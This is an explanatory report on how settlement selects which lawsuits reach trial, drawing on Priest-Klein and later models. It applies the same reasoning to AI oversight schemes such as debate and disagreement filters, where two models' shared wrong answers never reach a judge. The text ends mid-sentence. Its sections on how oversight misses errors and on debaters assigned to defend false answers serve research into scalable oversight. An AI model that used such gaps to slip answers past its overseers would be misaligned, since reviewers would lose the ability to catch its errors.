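# Which disputes reach a judge: the selection of cases for trial and for AI oversight

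## How settlement and model disagreement decide what a judge sees

Most legal disputes never come to trial. The two sides settle by agreeing to end the dispute without a court's decision, the person suing gives up, or a judge dismisses the claim early. The few cases that remain are not a random sample of all disputes, so a count of verdicts can be misleading about disputes in general. Legal scholars have studied this problem since the 1980s, and it has recently appeared in AI oversight. Some methods for checking AI work put the same question to two models and call in a judge only when their answers differ, so that judge also sees a selected set of cases.

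### From claim to verdict

Suppose a patient wakes from an operation with a damaged nerve and blames the surgeon. Her lawyer writes to the surgeon's insurer and asks for $200,000. If the insurer refuses, she can file a lawsuit as the plaintiff, with the surgeon as the defendant. The surgeon's lawyers may ask the court to dismiss the claim because the law would give her no remedy even if everything in it were true. If that fails, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and either may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves nothing to try. The case goes to trial only if it survives all these steps. The court then decides whether the surgeon took less care than the law requires. That required level of care is the decision standard, the line that separates cases the plaintiff should win from cases the defendant should win.

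The patient and the insurer can settle at any point, and they usually have reason to. Suppose both put her chance of winning at 50%, and a trial would cost each side $30,000. Going to trial is worth $70,000 to her on average (half of the $200,000 at stake, less her costs) and would cost the insurer $130,000 on average. Any payment between those two sums leaves both better off than a trial. If instead she puts her chance at 90% and the insurer puts it at 10%, she will accept no less than $150,000 and the insurer will pay no more than $50,000, so they go to trial.

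Few civil cases reach trial. According to the U.S. Courts table *Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*, the federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025. Of these, 60,674 ended without any action by the court, and another 318,461 ended before the pretrial stage, when a court prepares a case for trial. Only 1,681, or 0.4%, ended during or after a trial, compared with 4.3% in 1990.

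Judges dispose of many of the other 99.6% of cases on motions such as summary judgment, so the trial rate does not reveal how many cases settle. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains that George Priest and Benjamin Klein, whose 1984 article founded the study of the subject, made the mistake of inferring settlements from the trial rate of their day. It puts the American settlement rate at around two thirds. In other countries the rate is often 20% or lower.

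Whatever the exact share, the cases that settle differ from those that do not. In the example, the patient and the insurer went to court because they read the same facts very differently, and people seldom disagree that much when the facts are plain. If the surgeon had operated on the wrong arm, the insurer would have paid. For this reason, Priest and Klein's model predicts that tried cases will cluster around close calls, which are cases whose outcome is hard to predict because their facts lie near the decision standard. Other models of litigation predict a different pattern, but in nearly all of them the tried cases are unrepresentative in some way. The selection effect is the difference between the cases that reach a judge and all the cases that could have.

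Selection effects are hard to measure because the necessary evidence is usually missing. Researchers can look up the plaintiff win rate, the share of tried cases that the plaintiff wins, but they can seldom find out how the settled cases would have come out at trial. For example, if insurers settle promptly whenever a surgeon has plainly blundered, surgeons will win most of the remaining trials, and someone who counted only verdicts might conclude that injured patients rarely have a good claim.

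### Debate and the AI judge

An AI judge is a model, or a person assisted by models, that decides which of two answers from other models is right. It does not decide lawsuits. This report compares AI judges with courts only in how cases reach them.

Such a judge is needed when models do work that their supervisors cannot easily check, such as a long proof or a large program. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual framing, in which a weak but trustworthy judge, human or machine, has to evaluate the output of a more powerful system.

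One early answer was debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both models see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, so one model's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one model says Alaska while the other says Bali. Bali seems more appealing because it is warmer, but the first model points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this argument without having thought of the passport problem, because a model raised it.

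The scheme rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical matter and offered an analogy from the theory of computation and a small experiment in support. In the analogy, a judge able to make only quick checks could, with perfect play, settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory however long the computation takes. In the experiment, two programs saw the whole image of a handwritten digit, named different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the opposing programs chose the six.

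Irving and colleagues compared debate with legal argument, but noted that a defendant's lawyer has to argue for the defendant, while a model in their game may choose its answer, including the same answer as its opponent. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that if truth-telling wins, ties will be common between strong players, because a model that disputes a true statement loses. So the better debate works, the more often the judge will see two models giving the same answer. What happens to a question when the models agree depends on the scheme.

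### Three ways a question can reach an AI judge

In some schemes the judge rules on every answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate at Google DeepMind to train a model on competition mathematics. The model wrote a solution, the same model in a second role wrote a critique, and a weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post of the same title, liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who attacks the solution whether or not it is sound. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic either endorse or dispute the solution, and the judge ruled in both cases. Their records therefore include verdicts on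 answers both models accepted and on answers they disputed, so anyone can compare the two groups.

Other schemes save the judge's time with a disagreement filter, which sends a question to the judge only when two models answer it differently. The judge sees these contested cases but not the agreed cases, where the models give the same answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, applied such a filter to three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions. They had two strong models answer each question independently and discarded every question on which the answers matched. This left 620 contested cases across two pairs of models. They also kept only questions on which one of the two models was right, which requires an answer key. Someone running the filter on real work has no key, so some contested cases will reach the judge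 with both answers wrong.

The same filter applies, though often not by name, wherever one model checks another and people review only the objections. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes this kind of checking as a default tool of AI oversight. It misses shared errors, in which both models give the same wrong answer. Some papers call this false agreement. Because the models agree, just as they would if both were right, neither flags the answer for review.

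In much of the research literature, the experimenter assigns the sides. One model must argue for the correct answer and the other for an incorrect one, regardless of which answer each would have chosen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran most of their debates this way across nine tasks. They also tried an "open" version, in which one debater argued for the answer it would have chosen and the other had to oppose it. The 2018 digit experiment also cast one player as honest and the other as a liar.

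In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of one model a true and a false statement about a technical subject and told each copy to defend its own. They also required each copy to keep to a consistent general position, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift toward a shared view and express it in different words. Without that rule, some of the disputes might have ended before a judge could rule on them, even though each copy had been assigned a different statement to defend.

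Assigning sides suits these experimenters because they usually want to know whether a judge can pick out the truth after hearing both cases. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. But because the debaters disagree by assignment, such an experiment does not measure the effect of sending a judge only the questions on which models actually disagree.

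Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions and agree on 900 of them. An experimenter who assigns sides can stage a debate on all 1,000, with one model arguing for a true answer and the other for a false one, and may find that the judge picks the true answer 80% of the time. Under a disagreement filter, the same judge would see only the 100 questions on which the models disagree. If those are harder than average, 80% overestimates the judge's accuracy on them. Suppose also that the models give the same wrong answer to 50 of the 900 questions they agree on. In the staged debates, a model would be assigned to argue for the correct answer to each of those 50, but under the filter they never reach the judge, so all 50 errors stand.

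Recchia and colleagues make a related criticism of experiments that randomly assign a model the right or the wrong answer to defend. In real use, a judge often knows that the model is usually right and may therefore defer to it. A judge who deferred in these experiments would do badly, so they cannot show how much that knowledge alone weakens oversight.

### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

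Of the three arrangements, then, only the disagreement filter resembles settlement.

| | In court | Under a disagreement filter |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides | Plaintiff and defendant | Two models answering one question |
| What keeps a case from the judge | Settlement | The models give the same answer |
| What the judge does | Tries the case and gives judgment for one party | Reads both answers and picks one |
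| What stays unknown | How a court would have decided the settled cases | Whether the agreed answers are right |
| Why the sides avoid judgment | They bargain, to save costs and risk | Their answers happen to match |
| What they have at stake | Money, often reputation | Nothing, unless the verdict feeds into training |

The upper rows show why legal research is worth consulting when designing an oversight scheme. In both settings, someone other than the judge decides which cases the judge sees, and the remaining cases get no verdict. The last two rows show why the legal results should not be applied to AI oversight unchanged.

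The parties to a settlement know that they are in dispute. The patient and the insurer may each remain certain of being right but settle because a trial is expensive. Their interests stay opposed throughout, so each has a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case. The settlement amount also gives some indication of the claim's strength, since stronger claims usually settle for more. When two models give the same answer, there has been no dispute and there is no settlement amount, and neither model had an incentive to find the other's mistake.

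Debate for reward restores some of that opposition, because a critic that gets more reward when the solver loses has a reason to look for flaws. But a filter that skips the debate when the models already agree gives the critic no chance to look.

Models can also bargain over the answer itself. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the models on the contested cases could talk for up to five turns and concede before the judge ruled. They reached consensus in at least 96% of cases on every set of questions, and in one set of runs only 12 cases still had a disagreement for the judge to decide. The judge adopted the consensus almost every time. Yet the judges' final answers were right only about 62% of the time on average, so most of the failures must have been what the paper calls agreement traps, where both models end up with the wrong answer. This procedure is the closest thing in the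 AI literature to an out-of-court settlement, except that the models were trying to find the truth, whereas a patient and an insurer need only agree on a sum.

The most serious difference lies in why two models agree. Priest and Klein's model treats the plaintiff's and the defendant's errors in judging a case as independent, but models trained on similar material can make the same errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a small example, in which a panel of models was unanimous and genuinely wrong on four of 198 science questions. In each case the models shared a convention or a rule of thumb. On a chemistry question about the enthalpy of formation, they all followed the habit of reporting the figure per mole. Their agreement did not come from bargaining or from avoiding the cost of judgment. A less expensive judge would bring more disputes to trial in court, but it would not have brought these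 four questions to a judge who sees only disagreements.

In the imaginary scheme with 1,000 questions, the operator ends up with 100 verdicts and 900 answers that no judge has looked at. The verdicts show which model won more of the contested cases and, if somebody checks them, how often the judge chose well. But the operator has to decide whether to rely on all 1,000 answers. Legal scholars face the same problem when they try to draw conclusions about all cases from the ones a judge has decided.

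## Predicting which disputes go to trial

Drawing conclusions about disputes from verdicts requires an explanation of which disputes settle. The best-known explanation is in Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They supported it with graphs and simulations rather than proofs, and other scholars have since worked out which of its conclusions hold.

*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a driver who hit a man and is liable if she was going faster than the limit of 30 miles per hour. She remembers her last glance at the speedometer, he remembers how fast the car looked, and each is usually right to within 5 miles per hour. If she was doing 50, she may believe it was 45 and he may believe it was 55, but she loses at either speed, so they can settle. If she was doing 30, she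 may believe it was 25 and he may believe it was 35. Each then expects to win, which makes it harder to settle even though their errors are no larger.

### A dispute as a point on a line

Priest and Klein represent the facts of each dispute as a point, y, on a line. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further right y lies. The decision standard is another point, y\*. The court finds for the plaintiff if y is to the right of y\* and for the defendant if it is to the left.

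In this model, therefore, the true probability that the plaintiff wins at trial is either 0 or 1, and all the uncertainty comes from the parties, who do not know exactly where their dispute lies on the line. Most other models of litigation start from a probability, such as a 70% chance that the plaintiff will win. Klerman and Lee suggest that Priest and Klein may have avoided this because a party's estimate could fall outside the range of possible probabilities. If the true chance is 98% and the estimate can be 5 points off in either direction, it will sometimes be as high as 103%. The line has no ends, so the parties' errors can have the same typical size everywhere on it.

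The plaintiff's estimate of y is yp = y + εp, and the defendant's is yd = y + εd. The errors εp and εd are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ (sigma). About two thirds of errors fall within σ of zero, so a small σ means the parties estimate y accurately.

Each side knows that its estimate may be wrong. The plaintiff therefore imagines a bell curve of width σ centred on yp, and takes the share of that curve to the right of y\* as her probability of winning, Pp. The defendant does the same with yd and gets Pd, which is also a probability that the *plaintiff* wins. In symbols:

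Pp = Φ((yp − y\*)/σ) and Pd = Φ((yd − y\*)/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x.

### The trial condition

Next, each side compares a trial with a settlement. Let J be the damages the defendant must pay after losing, Cp and Cd the two sides' costs of a trial, and Sp and Sd their costs of settling. A trial is worth PpJ − Cp to the plaintiff on average, and settling costs her Sp, so she will accept no less than PpJ − Cp + Sp. The defendant expects a trial to cost PdJ + Cd, and will therefore pay no more than PdJ + Cd − Sd. They go to trial if her minimum is higher than his maximum. If C stands for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs together, this comes down to:

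Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

Economists call this the Landes–Posner–Gould condition, after William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould. Landes published first, in 1971, and Posner built on his work in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973). The left side is how much more optimistic the plaintiff is about her case than the defendant is. The right side is a threshold, the extra cost of a trial as a fraction of the damages.

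For the patient and the surgeon's insurer, J was $200,000, C was $60,000 and settling cost nothing, so the threshold was 0.3. Their estimates of 90% and 10% differed by 0.8, far more than the threshold.

Disagreement leads to a trial only when the plaintiff is more optimistic about her case than the defendant is. If she is more pessimistic, the left side is negative and they settle easily. An error that both sides make doesn't lead to a trial either. If both overlook the same document, their estimates shift together, and they may well settle for the wrong amount without ever finding out.

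When the gap exceeds the threshold, a trial is certain, because no payment exists that both sides would prefer to a trial. Priest and Klein also assume that the parties always settle if such a payment exists. This is much less obvious, because two stubborn negotiators can each hold out for most of the savings and end up in court, though both would have gained by settling.

### Why close calls go to trial

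Klerman and Lee illustrate the effect of the decision standard with two disputes. In both, the plaintiff's estimate lies one standard deviation to the right of the defendant's, so the parties' disagreement about the facts is the same size in each dispute.

In one dispute, the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard. Half of her bell curve lies to the right of y\*, so she gives herself a 50% chance. Only 16% of the defendant's curve lies to the right of y\*, so the gap is 34 percentage points. In the other dispute, the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations to the left of the standard and the defendant's is three. She puts her chance at about 2%, and the defendant puts it at 0.1%. The gap is only about 2 points because very little of either curve lies to the right of y\*.

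Priest and Klein set the threshold at one third in their simulations. The dispute with estimates of 50% and 16% goes to trial because the gap between them is just above that threshold, while the one with estimates of 2.2% and 0.1% settles.

The same reasoning gives the chance of a trial at every point on the line. When a dispute lies exactly on the standard, each party's estimate of the plaintiff's chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The plaintiff's estimate then exceeds the defendant's by more than one third in two cases out of nine, or 22%. The chance of a trial falls to 15% at one standard deviation from the standard in either direction, 4% at two, and about 0.5% at three. Close cases therefore go to trial far more often than clear ones, but even the closest usually settle, because a trial requires large errors that make both parties optimistic.

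### Why the win rate tends towards fifty percent

Suppose that of 1,000 disputes, 700 are clear for the defendant, 100 are clear for the plaintiff, and 200 are close calls, of which each side would win half. If all went to trial, plaintiffs would win 200, or 20%. Now suppose 2% of the clear disputes and 40% of the close calls go to trial.

| | Disputes | Trials | Plaintiff wins at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
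| Clear for the defendant | 700 | 14 | 0 |
| Close calls | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Clear for the plaintiff | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 96 | 42 |

Plaintiffs win 42 of the 96 trials, or 44%, more than twice their rate for all disputes. The rate is higher because of which disputes go to trial, not because of the law or the judges. Close calls make up a fifth of all disputes but five sixths of the trials, and plaintiffs win half of them.

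The 40% trial rate for close calls is high, since with a threshold of one third, at most 22% of even the disputes that fall exactly on the standard would go to trial. If 20% of the close calls went to trial, there would be 56 trials and plaintiffs would win 39% of them.

In the full model, two things push the win rate towards fifty percent. The first is symmetry. A dispute slightly to the right of the standard is exactly as likely to go to trial as one equally far to the left, because every pair of errors that leads to a trial on one side has an equally likely mirror image on the other. The second is that trials come from a narrow band around the standard, which shrinks as the parties become more accurate (as σ falls). A wide band may contain many more disputes on the left than on the right, but a very narrow one contains almost equal numbers, because the density of disputes barely changes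 across it.

Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, turned this into a proof. Let z be the distance of a dispute from the standard, measured in standard deviations, so that y = y\* + σz. Let Π(z) be the probability that a dispute at that distance goes to trial, and let g(y) describe how densely disputes lie around the point y. The plaintiff win rate is then:

∫ Π(z) g(y\* + σz) dz over z > 0, divided by the same integral over all z

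As σ shrinks towards zero, g(y\* + σz) approaches g(y\*) at every z. Since g(y\*) is a constant, it cancels, and the formula no longer depends on the distribution of disputes. The formula reduces to the area under Π to the right of the standard divided by the whole area. This ratio is one half because Π is symmetric. The difficult step was to show that these areas are finite, which Lee and Klerman did by proving that Π falls at least as fast as 1/z² far from the standard.

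The plaintiffs' win rate can approach 50% slowly. Suppose disputes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the decision standard is at 1. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win 16%. With a threshold of one third, the formula gives the following results.

| Parties' error (σ) | Disputes that go to trial | Plaintiff win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
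| 0.2 | 3% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 46% |

Even when 98.5% of disputes settle, the win rate at trial is still 4 percentage points short of its limit. It would reach that limit only if the parties made no errors, but then they would know who was going to win and would never go to trial.

### When one side has more at stake

The plaintiff's potential gain often differs from the defendant's potential loss, though the two have been equal in the discussion so far. A manufacturer that loses a product liability case may also suffer damage to its reputation and have the judgment used against it in later cases. In patent cases the plaintiff can have more at stake, because a ruling that the patent is invalid would also end its claims against every other infringer.

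Lee and Klerman follow the notation of Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*. The defendant loses J if the plaintiff wins, but the plaintiff gains αJ. If α is less than 1, the defendant has more at stake. With K standing for the threshold (C − S)/J, the trial condition becomes:

αPp − Pd > K

The injured patient in the earlier example puts her chance of winning at 90% and will accept no less than $150,000. If only the $200,000 is at stake, the defence prefers a trial whenever it puts her chance below 60%. If a verdict against the surgeon would also do $100,000 of damage to his reputation, and the defence takes this into account, it will refuse her demand only when it puts her chance below 40%. The defence therefore settles some disputes it would otherwise have fought, and it is surer of winning the ones it still takes to trial.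 As a result, the disputes that go to trial lie further to the left, and plaintiffs win fewer than half of them.

When the plaintiff has more at stake, the reasoning is reversed, and she wins more than half of trials. Lee and Klerman show that this holds regardless of the parties' accuracy if disputes are spread evenly along the whole line. For other distributions, they prove it only in the limit as σ approaches zero.

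If α is no greater than K, there are no trials, because even a plaintiff who is certain to win has too little to gain from one. If α is 1 + K or more, the plaintiff win rate approaches 100% as the parties' estimates become more accurate. The plaintiff values victory so highly that the defendant will not offer enough to settle, even when both know she will win. With K at one third, this happens once the plaintiff has a third more at stake than the defendant.

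### Six hypotheses, and what became of them

Lee and Klerman distinguish six hypotheses in the 1984 article, though readers have often reduced it to the claim that plaintiffs win half of all trials.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Tried cases are not a representative sample of disputes | True |
| Fifty-percent limit | As the parties become more accurate, the plaintiff win rate approaches 50%, if stakes are equal | True |
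| Irrelevance of the dispute distribution | In that limit, the spread of disputes along the line does not affect the win rate | True |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | True in the limit |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if the parties are very accurate, otherwise only sometimes |
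| No inferences | The win rate reveals nothing about the law or the people who apply it | False |

The four hypotheses marked as true hold for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and nowhere zero. Lee and Klerman proved them for Priest and Klein's own version of the model, in which the parties ignore how disputes are distributed, and for a version in which they take it into account. The two versions can differ because, if very few disputes of some kind lie to the right of the standard, a sensible plaintiff whose own case seems to lie there should suspect that she has misjudged it. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff’s Win Rate*, attributes Priest and Klein's omission of this inference to a mathematical mistake. Lee and Klerman consider the omission reasonable when the parties do not know the distribution. The omission does not affect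 the limit results, because any continuous distribution is nearly flat in a narrow enough band.

The fifty-percent bias hypothesis is the more useful of the two fifty-percent claims because it concerns actual courts, where parties make real errors, but it is also the weaker one. Lee and Klerman prove it for cases where the stakes are equal, the parties ignore the distribution of disputes, and that distribution is symmetric and log-concave, as the bell curve is. They also give a counterexample. Suppose half of all disputes lie just to the left of the standard and the other half far to the right. If all went to trial, plaintiffs would win exactly 50%. But the disputes far to the right are clear and nearly all settle, while those just short of the standard are close calls that often go to trial, and the defendant wins every one of them. Selection towards close calls can therefore move the plaintiff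 win rate from 50% almost to zero.

This distribution has gaps and jumps, but a continuous one can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Plaintiffs with strong claims would do well in such a world, but one could not tell this from the verdicts.

The no-inferences hypothesis did the most to discourage research, because if selection always brings the win rate back to the same level, scholars cannot detect a change in the law by counting verdicts before and after it. But *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) showed that, under a wide range of assumptions, plaintiffs win more trials when the law moves far enough in their favour, and that the increase is large enough to detect in samples of reasonable size.

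In the bell-curve example, suppose the decision standard moves from 1 to 0.5, so that plaintiffs would win 31% of all disputes instead of 16%. If σ is 0.5, the win rate at trial rises from 31% to 40%. If σ is 0.1, it rises only from 46% to 48%, and a researcher would need thousands of verdicts to detect the change. Selection hides part of the change in both cases, but nearly all of it only when the parties are very accurate.

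Gelbach considers Klerman and Lee too optimistic. He argues that a researcher can hardly tell whether their conditions hold, so assuming them is little different from assuming that selection causes no problem. Lee and Klerman themselves report an exception in which a change in the law that favours plaintiffs can lower plaintiffs' win rate at trial, if the parties know the distribution of disputes and make small enough errors.

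### How much depends on the assumptions

Priest and Klein made two mistakes in concluding that real courts were close to the limit. They treated a low trial rate as a high settlement rate, and they misjudged the threshold. They based their figure of one third on the contingency fee, the share of the proceeds that an American plaintiff's lawyer usually receives instead of hourly pay. But Klerman and Lee point out that the plaintiff pays a simple contingency fee whether the case settles or goes to trial, so the fee adds nothing to the difference between C and S. That difference should also include the defendant's costs.

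The model gives a reason to doubt the figure. With a threshold of one third, at most 22% of disputes can go to trial, however badly the parties misjudge them. But the American settlement rate is around two thirds, and the model assumes that all other disputes are tried, so matching that rate would require a threshold of at most about 0.18.

Critics have also asked why the parties do not share their estimates with each other. A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann implies that if they started from the same beliefs and each learned the other's estimate, they would end up agreeing, and every dispute would settle. Lee and Klerman reply that it is unclear why both parties would reveal their estimates truthfully. A plaintiff who admits to doubts can expect a lower offer. The parties may also start with different beliefs, in which case the theorem does not apply.

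Gelbach's main objection is to the fifty percent prediction itself. He shows that any plaintiff win rate is possible even when the parties have equal stakes and nearly perfect information, and when plaintiffs as a group hold the same range of beliefs as defendants. Suppose that in 980 of 1,000 disputes both sides know who would win, so they settle. In ten more, each side is certain it would lose, and these settle too. In the last ten, each side is certain it would win, and only these go to trial. Who wins them depends on which side tends to be right when the two disagree in this way. If the defendant is always right, plaintiffs win no trials, even if such disputes are only one in a million. Priest and Klein get fifty percent because the two sides in their model are not only accurate but also make errors of the same size and kind, so neither is more likely to be right when they disagree.

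The prediction that close cases are the most likely to go to trial holds up better. Klerman and colleagues dropped the assumption that the parties find every worthwhile settlement and used explicit bargaining rules instead. In most versions of their model, close cases were still the most likely to go to trial, unlike in models where one side has private information about the case. But the win rate depended on who made the offer. A plaintiff who can make a single final offer uses it to settle nearly all the disputes she would probably lose, along with those she is almost sure to win. She is likely but not certain to win the disputes that remain, so she wins more than half of her trials. When the defendant makes the offer, the plaintiff wins less than half. Klerman and colleagues therefore warn against treating a lopsided win rate as proof of lopsided cases, since one side can win most of the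 trials even if nearly all of them are close.

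## Checking whether selection favours one side

Priest and Klein assumed that both parties have equally good information, but in many disputes one side knows much more. In a malpractice suit, for example, the surgeon may know exactly what went wrong, while the patient was unconscious. When one side knows more, the cases that reach a judge need not be close calls, and the better-informed side wins more of them than it would if every dispute went to trial.

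Economists began to model such disputes just as Priest and Klein were writing. P'ng (1983), in *Strategic Behavior in Suit, Settlement, and Trial*, and Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, pioneered screening models, in which the side that knows less makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The offer screens the informed side because whether that side accepts depends on what it knows. Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs*, developed a signalling model, in which the informed side makes the offer and thereby reveals what it knows.

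### When the less informed side makes the offer

Suppose the damages at stake are 100 and a trial costs each side 10. Half of all defendants have a 20% chance of losing at trial, and the other half have an 80% chance. Each defendant knows his own risk, but the plaintiff knows only that the two groups are equally large. She demands one sum, and if the defendant refuses to pay it, they go to trial.

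A high-risk defendant expects a trial to cost him 90 (80 in damages on average, plus 10 in costs), so he will pay up to that much to settle. A low-risk defendant expects a trial to cost him 30 and will pay no more than that. The plaintiff therefore has two demands worth considering, 30 and 90.

| Demand | High-risk defendants | Low-risk defendants | Plaintiff's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Pay 90 | Refuse, and the trial is worth 10 to her | 50 |
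| 30 | Pay 30 | Pay 30 | 30 |

The plaintiff demands 90. Every high-risk defendant pays and every low-risk defendant goes to trial, so plaintiffs win 20% of trials. If all the disputes had gone to trial, plaintiffs would have won 50%.

The defendants in this example know their exact risk and the plaintiff is right about the average, so neither side is too optimistic. In each dispute that goes to trial, both sides would have preferred any settlement between 10 and 30. But if the plaintiff asked for 30, the high-risk defendants would also pay only 30. She accepts some wasteful trials to collect more from them.

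Her choice depends on the mix of defendants. Let qL and qH be the two groups' chances of losing, f the share of low-risk defendants, and K the two sides' trial costs as a fraction of the damages. In Gelbach's version of the condition, she makes the high demand if:

qH − qL > K × f/(1 − f)

In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.2. If more than three quarters of the defendants were low-risk, she would demand 30 and every dispute would settle.

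Bebchuk's own model has a continuous range of defendants instead of two groups. Defendants whose risk of losing is above a cutoff set by the demand pay, and the rest go to trial. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the costs are unchanged, the plaintiff's best demand is again 90. Defendants with less than an 80% chance of losing refuse it, so plaintiffs win 40% of the trials. The judge sees hopeless claims as well as evenly balanced ones, but not the strongest claims, because those settle.

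If a trial costs each side 20 instead of 10, the cutoff falls to 60%. Fewer disputes go to trial, and plaintiffs win only 30% of them. Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, used this pattern to distinguish such models from Priest and Klein's. As the share of disputes that go to trial falls, the plaintiff win rate should approach 50% if trials result from chance optimism, but 0 or 100% if they result from one side's private information.

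The plaintiff can also know more than the defendant. Suppose half of plaintiffs have a 20% chance of winning and half have an 80% chance, and the defendant makes the settlement offer. His best offer is 10, which the weak plaintiffs accept because a trial is worth no more to them. The strong plaintiffs refuse, go to trial and win 80% of the time.

### When the informed side makes the offer

Now suppose these plaintiffs make the demand. A trial would cost the defendant 90 on average against a strong plaintiff and 30 against a weak one. A strong plaintiff therefore asks for 90, but if the defendant paid 90 to everyone who asked for it, the weak plaintiffs would ask for it too.

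The defendant can prevent this by refusing often enough. A weak plaintiff who asks for 30 always gets it. If she bluffs by asking for 90, she gets 90 if he pays, but a trial is worth only 10 to her. If he refuses three in four demands for 90, bluffing also brings her 30 on average, so she gains nothing by it. A strong plaintiff still asks for 90, because even a trial is worth 70 to her. The defendant is willing to refuse at random because paying 90 and going to trial cost him the same on average. Only strong plaintiffs go to trial, and they win 80% of the time, compared with 50% for all disputes.

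In Reinganum and Wilde's original model, the plaintiff's private knowledge concerns the size of her damages. Klerman and Lee adapted it in 2014 so that the private knowledge concerns the chance of winning. With a continuous range of cases, their version has no cutoff, and the probability of a trial changes smoothly with the strength of the case. If the defendant is the informed side and q is the plaintiff's chance of winning, that probability, as Gelbach writes it, is:

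1 − exp(−(1 − q)/K)

With K at 0.2, a defendant who is certain to lose never goes to trial. A defendant with an 80% chance of losing goes to trial 63% of the time, and one with a 20% chance goes 98% of the time. Signalling therefore favours the side that knows more, as screening does, but some cases of nearly every strength reach the judge.

### Why any win rate is possible

Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used this bias to predict how often plaintiffs win in different areas of law. Plaintiffs should win less than half of trials where defendants have better information, more than half where plaintiffs do, and half where neither side has an advantage. The informed side wins more often, even if it argues no better in court, because it settles the cases it expects to lose.

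However, private information alone does not justify comparing the plaintiffs' win rate at trial with one half. Suppose a quarter of defendants have an 80% chance of losing and the rest have a 95% chance. With damages of 100 and costs of 10 each, the plaintiff does best to demand 105, which only the 95% group will pay. The others go to trial, and plaintiffs win 80% of those trials even though the defendants are better informed. The defendants' advantage appears only when that 80% is compared with the 91% of all disputes that plaintiffs would have won if all had been tried.

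Plaintiffs also won 80% of trials in the signalling example, but they would have won only 32% of the settled cases, which consisted of all the weak claims and a quarter of the strong ones. So the same trial win rate can occur when the settled claims are mostly weak or when they are even stronger than the tried ones. *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell, 1996) established the general result using a screening model with two groups. Plaintiffs can win any share of trials, and whatever that share is, they could have won any other share of the settled cases had those gone to trial. Shavell concluded that there was no reason to treat 50% as a central tendency.

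Even when one side clearly wins less often at trial than it would across all disputes, private information is only one possible reason. A surgeon may know more than the patient, but he may also have more to lose because his reputation is at stake. Either would lead the defence to settle its worst cases and win more of the rest, so we can't tell from a low win rate for patients which is responsible.

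Gelbach shows that it is hard to infer from verdicts why disputes went to trial. He reduces each model to three parts: what the two sides believe about the plaintiff's chances, which combinations of beliefs lead to a trial, and how often the plaintiff wins for each combination. He proves that a generalised Priest–Klein model, in which costs and stakes may vary across disputes, can reproduce all three parts of any other model.

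The screening example illustrates this. Suppose the plaintiff always puts her chance of winning at 50%, while a low-risk defendant puts it at 20% and a high-risk defendant at 80%. The two sides' trial costs come to a fifth of the damages, so under the Landes–Posner–Gould condition they go to trial if her estimate exceeds his by more than 0.2. She goes to trial against a low-risk defendant, because the gap is 0.3, and settles with a high-risk one, because it is −0.3. The same disputes reach the judge as before, and plaintiffs again win 20% of them, but now they go to trial because the plaintiff is too optimistic about the defendant she faces, rather than because she is holding out for a larger payment.

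Better data could sometimes rule out the Landes–Posner–Gould condition. If the stakes are equal, a plaintiff goes to trial under that condition only when she puts her chance above K. If plaintiffs' estimates are right on average, such confident plaintiffs cannot lose very often. Let L be the share of disputes that go to trial and W the plaintiff win rate. Gelbach shows that the condition cannot hold if:

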